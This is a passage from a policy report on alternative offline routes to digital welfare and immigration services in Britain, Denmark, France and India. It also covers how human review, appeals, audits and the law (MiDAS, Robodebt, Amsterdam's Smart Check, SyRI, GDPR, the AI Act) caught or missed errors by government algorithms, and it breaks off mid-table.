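Alternative routes worked best when people could use them on request, without first proving that the main channel had failed. Phone claims in Britain and exemptions from digital post in Denmark both kept people in touch with the state, although many who could have used them probably never heard of them. In France, applicants for residence permits had to show that the official website could not take their application, and the country's highest administrative court still found serious problems four years after a landmark ruling. Most of this evidence comes from rules, rulings and interviews, so it shows where routes failed more clearly than how many people they helped.

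### Claiming Universal Credit by phone

Under DWP's staff guidance, the *Assisted Digital overview*, very few people should need to claim Universal Credit by phone. The guidance, which the department gave to Parliament in 2024, divides people who struggle online into two groups. People who need assisted digital support can claim online with coaching. The digitally excluded, "a very small number of people", cannot claim online because of illness, disability or legal restrictions. Staff may offer them a phone claim after making all reasonable attempts to get them online, and may consider a home visit only after trying the phone.

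The guidance treats online shopping, an email address or a Facebook account as a sign that someone has some IT skills and might manage the website with help. These are weak signs, and one woman who claimed by phone told DWP's researchers that she ordered things on her smartphone but was not comfortable with technology. Mistakes on a benefit claim can also leave someone unable to pay their rent, whereas a shopping order is easy to correct.

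Under the guidance, staff must let anyone who "insists on making a claim by phone" do so, even if they are not digitally excluded. Anyone who knows to insist can therefore claim by phone, but the guidance does not require staff to tell callers this. Parts of the document may be out of date, since it still refers to Verify, which the government closed in 2023.

*Qualitative research with Universal Credit telephone claimants* (2023) reports on interviews held in March and April 2023 with 30 people who had found the telephone route. Of these, 24 had a physical or mental health condition. Some were homeless, had recently left prison or were escaping domestic abuse. Many saw the phone as their only option. They had heard about it from relatives, support workers, jobcentre staff or the charity Citizens Advice, or had rung the helpline.

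Even where an alternative to the online form existed, some people had to argue for it. A former social worker asked for a paper form, but the helpline told her that she could not have one and should apply online. Staff offered a phone claim only after she explained that the internet made her anxious. A man with arthritis filled in the online form incorrectly three times, and each time he got a message that he did not qualify. A jobcentre adviser then completed a new claim for him, and he later received the benefit. If he had believed the message, he would have been wrongly excluded and nobody would have recorded the error.

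Once people got through, making the claim usually went well. One call took five minutes and another about 15, while a three-way call with Citizens Advice took an hour. Advisers explained questions and checked the answers, but they used the same options as the website. A woman who had left an abusive relationship and moved in with her sister found that none of the listed living arrangements described hers, and the adviser could not add one. This left it unclear whether she would claim housing costs.

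Managing the claim afterwards was harder. DWP usually sent a text asking the claimant to call, and most people liked this because they could ring back when it suited them. But some staff also left messages in the online journal, which phone claimants could not see. One man who could not read or write said his adviser still asked whether he had checked his journal, although his difficulty was in his notes. Another learned only when he rang up that he had been awarded the benefit, because the letter was in the journal. A third waited for a phone interview that never came, then found the jobcentre had recorded him as missing an in-person appointment.

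Relying on phones also excluded some people. One man missed texts about his appointments because the police had taken his phone, and DWP cut his benefit as a sanction. While recruiting for the study, the researchers found that some people in temporary accommodation had no phone number. DWP's guidance tells staff to enter eleven zeros for such claimants, which allows the form to be completed but leaves no way to text them.

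All 30 people interviewed had found the route, so the interviews cannot show how many others needed it and gave up. The surveys described earlier give a rough idea. In 2017, 3% of people starting a claim did so by phone. In 2023, about one in ten claimants could not manage online even with help, or were not sure whether they could. The surveys asked different questions six years apart, but the gap suggests that the phone route reached only some of those who needed it.

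The interviews also show what to look for if an AI agent replaces the online form. A phone line on which staff type callers' answers into the agent would help people who cannot use a screen, but not people whose circumstances the agent cannot record. The second group would need a caseworker who can open a claim without the agent.

### Denmark's exemptions from digital post

Since November 2014, people in Denmark aged 15 or over have had to receive letters from public authorities in an online mailbox called Digital Post. They could apply to their municipality for an exemption and keep getting paper letters. Accepted reasons included a disability, no home computer, difficulty with the language and practical trouble getting the digital login. Because these reasons were about the person's situation, nobody had to try the mailbox and fail first.

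About one in ten people in that age group had an exemption when the system became compulsory. By 2025 the share had fallen to just over 5%, or roughly 270,000 people. These numbers are large for an exception, which suggests that ordinary people could get one. It is less clear why the share fell. Some people learned to use the mailbox or bought a computer, and many of the oldest users have died, but others may have handed their login to a relative.

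Many more people struggle with digital services than have an exemption. A 2021 study by the Danish digitisation agency and the national association of municipalities estimated that 17% to 22% of adults had difficulty with them. Not all of these people need paper letters, since someone may be able to read a message but not fill in a tax form. But the state automatically opened a mailbox for people who did nothing, and a letter legally counts as delivered once it is in the mailbox, even if nobody opens it. Someone who has never heard of the exemption can therefore miss a deadline without knowing a letter exists, much like the former Universal Credit claimants who had stopped reading their journals.

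The exemption covers only post. Separate Danish laws made many online forms compulsory, but they require the municipality to offer another way to apply if it cannot expect the person to use the online form. A pensioner with an exemption may receive a paper letter about a benefit and still have to persuade an official to accept a paper application for it.

Paper mail also depends on services outside the government's control. PostNord, the national postal company, stopped delivering letters at the end of 2025. Letter volumes had fallen by more than 90% since 2000, partly because the state had moved its own post online. A private delivery company took over, so people with an exemption still get their letters, but they may have to travel further to post a reply because PostNord's letterboxes are gone.

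### Residence permits in France

France is the clearest case of a court requiring an alternative route, though the requirement achieved little at first. In March 2021 the government decreed that foreigners must apply for certain residence permits through a website called ANEF. Organisations that support migrants challenged the decree at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

The Conseil d'État ruled in June 2022 that the government could make an online service compulsory, but only if people kept normal access to the public service and could exercise their rights. Its *Can individuals be obliged to carry out administrative procedures online?* explains that officials must consider how complex the procedure is, how the website works and what difficulties users may have. Residence permits needed special care because someone whose application is never registered can lose the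 right to stay in the country.

The court ruled that, for these permits, the administration must help people without digital access or skills, and must provide a substitute route if the website's design or operation still stops someone from applying. The government had planned for help but not for a substitute, so the court partly annulled the decree. It also ordered officials, in the meantime, to accept applications by other means when the website made filing impossible.

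An alternative route can satisfy a weak version of the requirement even if it is much slower than the main one. At the prefecture of Seine-Saint-Denis, the state's local office in a suburban area north-east of Paris, people could also request an appointment by post, but the prefect said that postal requests had no priority. The Tribunal administratif de Montreuil (2022), the local administrative court, still treated the post as an alternative to the website, because the applicants had not shown that it was impossible to get an appointment that way.

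In April 2023, ten months after the ruling, LDH (2023), the French human rights league, complained that prefectures were still not respecting their obligations. By then the government had issued a new decree, and an order in August filled in the details. Gisti's *Mémoire complémentaire* (2026), a court filing by six organisations including the migrants' rights group Gisti, quotes both texts. Under them, an applicant has to get through several stages:

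1. Try to apply on the website.
2. Use the official help, either from a national contact centre or at a digital help point in a prefecture.
3. Wait for the prefecture to establish that applying online is technically impossible and to issue an invitation to use the substitute route. A document from the contact centre confirming the problem can replace the invitation.
4. Book an appointment in person. The prefecture must offer at least two ways to book, one of them offline.

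The last stage is well designed, but few people may reach it. The officials who run the website also decide whether it has failed, and the texts quoted in the filing set no deadline for that decision. An applicant whose permit expires next month could lose the right to work while waiting for an answer. The organisations had asked the interior minister to set short deadlines. If the contact centre had not answered by then, its silence would count as proof that the person could not use the site, and the prefecture would have to offer an appointment. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal under French law.

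According to the filing, contact centre staff often knew nothing about the applicant's case, some help points could be reached only online, and people who were clearly stuck could not get the substitute route. Gisti and its partners wrote the filing to win their case, so their claims need independent support.

In a May 2026 ruling on France's online system for residence permits, the Conseil d'État acknowledged the contact centre, the help points and the substitute route, but found that malfunctions were still seriously affecting some applicants' rights. Groupe SOS, one of the ten organisations that brought the case, reports in *Titres de séjour* (2026) that the interior ministry had announced the recruitment of 500 staff and other corrective measures in an instruction dated 5 April, five days before the hearing. The court ordered the state to take several measures to guarantee normal access,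 according to its *Public services*. Groupe SOS puts the deadline at six months, which ran to early November 2026. In *Plateforme ANEF*, a written question in the National Assembly, Abdelkader Lahmar asked the minister how he would respond.

The French cases suggest that a legal duty to provide a fallback route gives people something to enforce, since both rulings led to new measures. But enforcing it took campaigners four years, longer than an individual applicant can wait.

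The Brussels region chose a simpler rule in an ordinance adopted in January 2024. The ordinance moves the region's administrative procedures online and also requires authorities to provide offline contact, for which it lists in-person service, phone and post. Residents do not have to show that a website failed, but an authority can be excused if offline access would be a disproportionate burden. That exception could weaken the rule over time, because each counter visit looks more expensive as fewer people use the counter.

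### What India's rules promise when a check fails

For years, India has on paper protected people whose Aadhaar check fails. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 lets the government require people claiming benefits to either authenticate or prove that they have an Aadhaar number. Someone who has not been assigned a number must be offered another "viable" way to prove who they are. That alternative did little for many families in Jharkhand, whose members had numbers that nobody had linked to the family's ration card.

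In October 2017, after reports of starvation deaths, the agency that runs Aadhaar told departments to provide a fallback for failed fingerprint scans. Staff were to try another scan or a code sent by text. If that failed too, they were to give the person the benefit based on the Aadhaar card and record the case in an exceptions register. The instruction came more than a year after Jharkhand had introduced its scanners.

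A year later the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare by four votes to one. The majority relied partly on the government's assurance that nobody would lose benefits because authentication failed, and it would not strike the programme down over exclusion it considered unproven. Researchers had not yet published the results of the Jharkhand trial, which would have given the judges a measured estimate of exclusion. In dissent, Justice D.Y. Chandrachud argued that people's rights could not depend on the probability that a scan would work. The court gave children stronger protection, ruling that no child could lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number and that officials had to accept other documents instead.

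That ruling helps explain two notices from October 2026. Patrika presented the first, dated 14 October, as relief for everyone whose fingerprints fail, including people collecting rations and pensions. But Jagran Josh's *PM CARES for Children Scholarship* (2026) and The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) describe a notice of the same date from the same ministry covering only one scholarship scheme. It makes Aadhaar authentication or proof of an Aadhaar number a condition of the scholarship, but no child may lose the money because authentication failed or because they have no number yet. The notice probably would not help a pensioner at a ration shop.

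The second notice, dated 16 October, applies similar rules to a scholarship for younger pupils from disadvantaged castes and other eligible groups. Patrika's *Aadhaar Authentication Rules* (2026) lists a birth certificate, ration card, passport and school certificate among the acceptable documents. The department must record which pupils qualify this way, audit the records from time to time and publicise the rules through the media. These duties matter as much as the list of documents, because parents need to know about the exception and officials need to be able to check whether staff use it.

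The documents required for an exception can create a new barrier. A child without an Aadhaar number must show proof of having applied for one, so the exception is partly a grace period. A ration card is one way to prove a child's relationship to a parent, but Jharkhand cancelled more than a third of the ration cards that had no linked Aadhaar number. A family without a linked Aadhaar number could therefore lose the document it would need to use instead.

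Delhi's government went further in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026) reports that Aadhaar authentication will remain voluntary on the city's new data platform for residents, and that the IT department must tell people about the alternatives. But replacing one compulsory document with another would recreate the problem. The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits* (2026) describes the group's letter to a central minister who had reportedly said voter ID would replace Aadhaar for identifying beneficiaries. The group wanted an assurance that people would not need to be on the electoral roll to receive welfare. Otherwise, a mistake in the roll could prevent someone from both voting and receiving a pension.

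Evidence on how the exceptions work in practice is poor. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* argues that they create two tiers of service, because people who pass the scan are served at once while the rest go through a slow manual check that depends on local staff. The article also says that nobody systematically tracks how often staff use exceptions or what happens to the people involved. Its estimate of 20.3 million failures in 312 million attempts a month is less useful, because it has no source and seems inconsistent with the article's other figure of about 96 million biometric checks a day, or nearly 2.9 billion a month. Failed attempts also don't show how many people were shut out, since many people succeed on a second try.

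Staff in Andhra Pradesh had used manual overrides routinely, whereas the 2017 instruction treated them as a last resort.

### When someone cannot pass a face check

Some people cannot pass an identity check however many times they try. Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, could not open a bank account because the identity check required her to blink at a camera. She and other survivors went to the Supreme Court, as did Amar Jain, a lawyer who is blind. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) explains that companies use such checks to control access to banking and mobile phone services, and that the checks' designers had not considered disabled users.

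On 30 April 2025 the court ruled for the petitioners. According to Bakshi (2025), in *'Right To Digital Access Part Of Article 21'*, the court treated digital access as part of the constitutional right to life and said the state must make its own portals accessible to everyone. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* reports that the judges' detailed directions included an accessible alternative way to complete the check, sign language interpretation, and public services in Braille and easy-to-read formats. Courtbook's *Supreme Court Declares Digital Access as Fundamental Right Under Article 21* also lists helplines, staff training and campaigns to publicise the alternatives.

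Regulators relayed the ruling fairly quickly. The Department of Telecommunications sent *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025) to phone companies within two weeks. RBI, the central bank, did not send *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025) to banks, credit agencies and payment companies until August. Neither circular shows whether a branch will now open an account for someone who cannot blink.

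The case was mainly about private companies, but it also matters for benefits. A person may need a bank account to be paid and a mobile number to receive the one-time code that replaces a failed fingerprint. If a face check blocks both, someone entitled to an exception from the welfare department could still be unable to use it.

### Help from relatives, charities and paid agents

When official routes are hard to find, most people turn to someone they know. This often works for the first claim, but it can leave a person dependent for as long as they receive the benefit. Several phone claimants told DWP's researchers that a son or daughter could have filled in the online form, but that they did not want to ask for help every time DWP sent a message. Relatives who help also learn about the claimant's health, savings and relationships. The relative with the password may be a partner who controls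 the claimant's money, and whom the claimant most needs to keep out of the account.

Charities offer more expertise. Since 2019 DWP has funded Citizens Advice to run Help to Claim, which supports people until their first full payment. In 2022 the service moved from face-to-face appointments to phone and web chat, so people who cannot cope with either now have to find other local advice. It also stops just as claimants have to start reporting changes and answering journal messages.

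Libraries provide computers and often someone willing to help, but librarians are not benefits advisers, and a claim can take longer than a booked session. Some people DWP interviewed in rural areas had no library within easy reach. Others said the cost of travel would be a problem even if jobcentres had more computers.

Official helpers work under restrictions too. DWP tells jobcentre staff never to enter information for a claimant, because the claimant is responsible for its accuracy. The rule keeps that responsibility clear, but it is hard on someone who cannot type or read. Staff did not always follow it. The man whose three online attempts failed got his benefit because an adviser filled in the form.

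Where free help is scarce, people turn to paid intermediaries such as Kenya's cyber cafés and India's Common Service Centres, a large network of government-backed kiosks whose operators earn a fee for each transaction. A kiosk in the next village may be far more useful than a free office in the district capital. But operators earn more when they work quickly and customers come back, and it is the customer who suffers the consequences of a wrong entry. In 2017 the agency that runs Aadhaar said it had barred about 49,000 enrolment operators for violations that included overcharging.

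Some intermediaries are criminals. In 2019, fraudsters in Britain offered people on older benefits a supposed government grant, used their details to claim Universal Credit online and kept part of the advance payment. The victims owed DWP the whole advance, and some lost their existing benefits because of the claim.

It would help if people could authorise a helper without giving away their password. France's Aidants Connect service lets accredited helpers log in under their own names and records what the person has authorised them to do. The organisations challenging the residence permit website wanted similar access for lawyers, with copies of any requests for documents or decisions. An AI agent acting for a claimant would need the same arrangement, so that investigators could later separate what the claimant said from what the agent entered.

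### What it costs to keep several channels

The main argument against alternative routes is their cost. In the year to February 2023, about 1.9 million Universal Credit registrations became claims. I assume that each phone claimant uses four hours of staff time in the first year, to allow for the claim and several later calls, and that staff time costs £30 an hour. That comes to £120 per person.

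| Share of new claimants using the phone | People | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, as in the 2017 survey | 57,000 | £6.8 million |
| 10%, roughly those who could not manage online even with help | 190,000 | £22.8 million |
| 40%, if everyone who prefers a person or paper used it | 760,000 | £91.2 million |

Claimants who stay on the benefit would add to the cost in later years. But the £120 for the phone service is less than a single adult aged 25 or over would lose in ten days without the standard allowance, which is a little more than £400 a month. DWP's budget does not show this comparison, because it counts the phone calls as spending and the unclaimed benefit as a saving.

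A stronger objection than the money, in the last row of the table, is that if the phone were open to all and well advertised, people who could have gone online might fill the queue ahead of people who could not. Missouri's call centre shows how badly that can end. DWP has responded by keeping its open-door rule quiet and steering callers towards the website, which shortens the queue but favours confident and persistent callers. Denmark's method, in which a person gives a reason once and the municipality records it, suits the problem better. By contrast, the British man with arthritis said that helpline staff suggested claiming online every time he rang, and he wished they would put a note on his account.

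Offices have higher fixed costs than phone lines, but several services can share a counter and split those costs. Staff can also answer calls during quiet hours and still be there when someone arrives without a phone. Closing an office shifts some of its work to others. When Social Security offices closed in the United States, queues at neighbouring offices grew longer.

Removing a channel can also cost more than expected if the government later has to rebuild it. The French interior ministry moved permit applications online partly to make its offices more efficient, and then had to announce 500 extra staff. At an assumed €45,000 each, they would cost €22.5 million a year.

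## Did human review, appeals and audits catch wrong decisions?

Human review, appeals and audits all caught some wrong decisions, but none did so reliably. Staff often missed errors that came from the rules they had to apply, and most people with a wrong decision never appealed. An audit worked well in Amsterdam, where officials tested a welfare model on real applications and dropped it when it performed badly. The laws behind these safeguards mainly cover decisions, so they may not apply to an AI agent that only gives advice or fills in a form.

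### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

MiDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system, closed some cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. The state later re-examined the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that people had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two groups:

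| | Computer only | Investigator involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Published error rates for MiDAS differ so much partly because they cover different kinds of cases. The 93% figure that the Associated Press (2017) reported came from an early batch of cases handled only by computer, while the 47.5% figure came from a partly finished review of cases that staff had handled.

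Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to fail the review, but 44% of them still failed, which is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and may have referred those with stronger evidence.

Most of these errors came from one rule, which averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, the original finding relied on this averaging in 72% of the staff cases reversed by May 2017. If those findings had been sound, the agency would have reversed about 13% of the staff cases instead of 47.5%. An investigator could check the arithmetic carefully and still accuse an innocent person, because the method was wrong. The federal Department of Labor eventually disallowed the method.

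Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. Most people whose findings the state reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

### Why people miss an algorithm's mistakes

Many governments promise that a person will check an algorithm's output. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that make this promise. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

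A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an official who approves every recommendation still counts as a human in the process. Giving staff real discretion does not solve the problem either, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They tend to defer to a machine and look less hard for other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often did the opposite, overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. Several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

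Policies that require meaningful oversight usually expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. In the experiments Green reviews, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. The task is also hard because agencies often adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge whether each prediction is right.

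Green also argues that human oversight lets senior officials avoid blame. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that sorted jobseekers, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. If the algorithm is wrong, the caseworker who accepted its result looks responsible, although someone else chose the system and set the workload.

A later experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany supports much of this. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each participant to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some participants worked alone. Others saw ratings from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers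 told the participants who saw ratings which AI had produced them, and warned those with the second AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those working alone tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory AI tended to favour men. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, so they were not following it blindly. But their disagreements did not remove the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

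The experiment was about hiring and lending, and participants earned only a few euros from their choices. The Los Angeles trial was closer to the setting of a benefits office, and its caseworkers also accepted many wrong suggestions from a chatbot.

People can still work well with an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The teams didn't have to use the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of these decisions.

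Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency did not investigate more families overall. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool reduced the need to search through a family's history, so they could pay more attention to recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this is less certain because the law did not allow them to test an algorithm without human judgement.

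The child protection teams had advantages that Michigan's investigators lacked. They knew what the caller had just alleged, which was not part of the algorithm's data, and they discussed each case with colleagues. They also received a score to consider, whereas MiDAS gave investigators an accusation and rules for resolving it. Green's review itself mentions a Pennsylvania county where child protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so the evidence does not justify concluding that people cannot oversee algorithms.

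Green's proposed remedy fits both results. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval after a public review. A trial like the one in child protection could supply that evidence. In Michigan, before staff accused anyone, reviewers might have asked whether averaged wages could prove fraud.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop Robodebt

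An appeal can correct a wrong decision only if someone files it. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total from the period the state reviewed. The state later reversed roughly nine times as many unappealed findings. People who didn't appeal may have missed the notice, misunderstood it or assumed they could not win.

In Australia, people appealed against Robodebt and won, but the scheme continued. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could set aside a benefit debt. From March 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged tax data did not prove a debt. The department had to show what a person had earned in each fortnight.

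These rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish its decisions on benefits or set binding precedents. The department could have challenged them at the next tier, where a published decision would have attracted attention from lawyers and other claimants. Instead it accepted its losses, each of which involved only one debt, and continued to average other people's incomes. People who later received notices had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had already rejected the method.

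Claimants then went to the Federal Court, whose judgments are public. The first, Madeleine Masterton, got no ruling on the method because the department dropped her debt after she sued. Deanna Amato's case went further. The department had taken a tax refund of about A$1,700 towards an alleged debt of about A$2,750 from her time as a student. After she sued, it obtained her actual pay details and found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48.

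The government conceded, and on 27 November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the court declared that the department had not had enough evidence to demand the money. Ministers had announced about a week earlier that they would stop raising debts based only on averaged income. The declaration concerned one person, but the same flaw applied to every debt calculated the same way, and the government announced refunds the following year.

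A single appeal can help the person who brings it without changing the rule. To learn from appeals, an agency could record why it loses them and look for other people with the same problem. Otherwise, claimants may need a lawyer who will reject a favourable settlement and continue the case until a court rules on the method.

### Making Idaho explain its formula

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, lawyers in Idaho challenged a formula on behalf of everyone it affected. The state's Medicaid programme used the formula to set annual budgets for the home care of adults with developmental disabilities, based on staff assessments of each person's needs. When some budgets fell sharply in 2011, the notices did not explain why. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

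The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012. The court made the state disclose how the formula worked, which let experts examine how it had been built. The formula was meant to predict costs from past records, but officials had discarded about two thirds of those records as unreliable before building it. The notices gave only a new budget, so nobody outside the state could have found this by reading one.

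In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process. The judge also found the appeal process inadequate, because people with severe disabilities could not be expected to contest a budget without help. The court ordered the state to correct the formula, test it regularly, and ensure that participants had suitable representatives. In a settlement the following year, the state agreed to develop a replacement formula.

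A class action reaches people who would never have appealed, which the Australian tribunal could not do. Disclosure also let families challenge the formula itself. Without it, each family could only have argued that its own budget was too low, and the state could have raised a few budgets while leaving the formula unchanged. But the ruling took four years and depended on lawyers who could afford expert help.

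### Amsterdam tests its own model

Officials can also look for errors before anyone is harmed. Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, though a flag did not mean a refusal. By the city's figures, more than half of such investigations had found no wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors.

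The model used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city also consulted outside experts and chose a type of model that let staff trace each score back to the information behind it. The city's council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded it to remove some variables, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 the council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

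The city then ran the model on recent applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the original model for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 177 | 137 |
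| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 44% | 26% |

The model was harsher on people without Dutch citizenship by three of these measures, but harsher on Dutch citizens by the measure in the third row, because a flag against a Dutch citizen was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When those shares differ, a model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once. The shares may themselves reflect bias, because the city admitted that the judgements behind them were partly subjective.

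Amsterdam decided to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of mistaken investigations. It changed how much weight the model gave to past cases involving Western and non-Western nationalities, and the gap on that measure almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between parents who looked after children full time and other applicants.

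The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than non-citizens. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold for a flag too low, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. With so few applications, some of this may be due to chance.

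The responsible city official stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm, according to Pulitzer Center. The audit succeeded because the city had measured wrongful flags and was willing to act on the results. Lighthouse Reports found less caution in Rotterdam, which said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and at France's family benefits agency, which said it had never audited its model for bias.

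Stopping the model did not make the process fair. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. The city had promised a report on caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. Hans de Zwart, a former adviser to the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An audit of wrongful flags could not identify these people, because it covered only applicants.

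Publishing information about a model is also a weak substitute for testing it. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness* (an automatic translation of the original title), marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still makes two claims that the pilot had contradicted: that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process, and that it identifies suspicious applications better than staff.

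### The ruling against SyRI

Amsterdam disclosed its model voluntarily, but the Dutch national government had refused to disclose the model used in an earlier system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined records from different public bodies, including data on work, benefits, taxes and housing, and produced reports on people it flagged as more likely to have committed fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods, and residents did not normally learn that it had analysed their data.

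Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert who had warned about digital welfare, submitted an opinion supporting them. The government argued that a risk report had no direct legal consequences, because an official would investigate before anyone lost a benefit. It also argued that publishing the model would help fraudsters avoid detection.

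In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the system's secrecy kept anyone from verifying how it selected people or whether it discriminated. They also held that a risk report could significantly affect someone's private life even if it led to no penalty.

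The SyRI ruling is especially useful against hidden systems because the plaintiffs did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person, which would have been almost impossible without access to the model. The ruling did not ban risk scoring, so a government could try again with a more open model and better safeguards. Smart Check addressed many of the court's concerns about secrecy but still performed badly.

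### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit has such effects. But national law can authorise these decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, and agencies can try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each result.

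The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that second gap in December 2023, in a case about a woman who was refused a loan and SCHUFA, the German company that calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the scoring company could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could say that it did not know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that staff at a benefits agency almost always follow, though the court did not say how often they would have to follow it.

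Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. It allows organisations to fully automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so those limits would apply to many disability benefit decisions. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and approving it without considering it doesn't qualify as meaningful. Britain therefore relies more on people challenging decisions afterwards, although few people did so in Michigan.

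The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons" for essential benefits and services (quoted in Nowak 2026, *AllotNet*). Such systems will need testing, record-keeping and human oversight. *Better together* explains that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to understand and respond to anomalies in the system's output, but the experiments suggest that many will find this difficult.

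These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the new date in Article 113 of the AI Act, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

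In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo on federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or access to important services. Agencies must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and offer human review and a way to appeal, though they can grant waivers. The memo does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, food aid and Medicaid, so it would not have covered MiDAS.

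### Agents that only advise or fill in forms

Most of these rules depend on whether the software makes or strongly influences an official decision. Courts have not settled how they apply to AI agents, but their wording suggests the following:

| | Agent advises a claimant | Agent fills in a claimant's form | Agent recommends a decision to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
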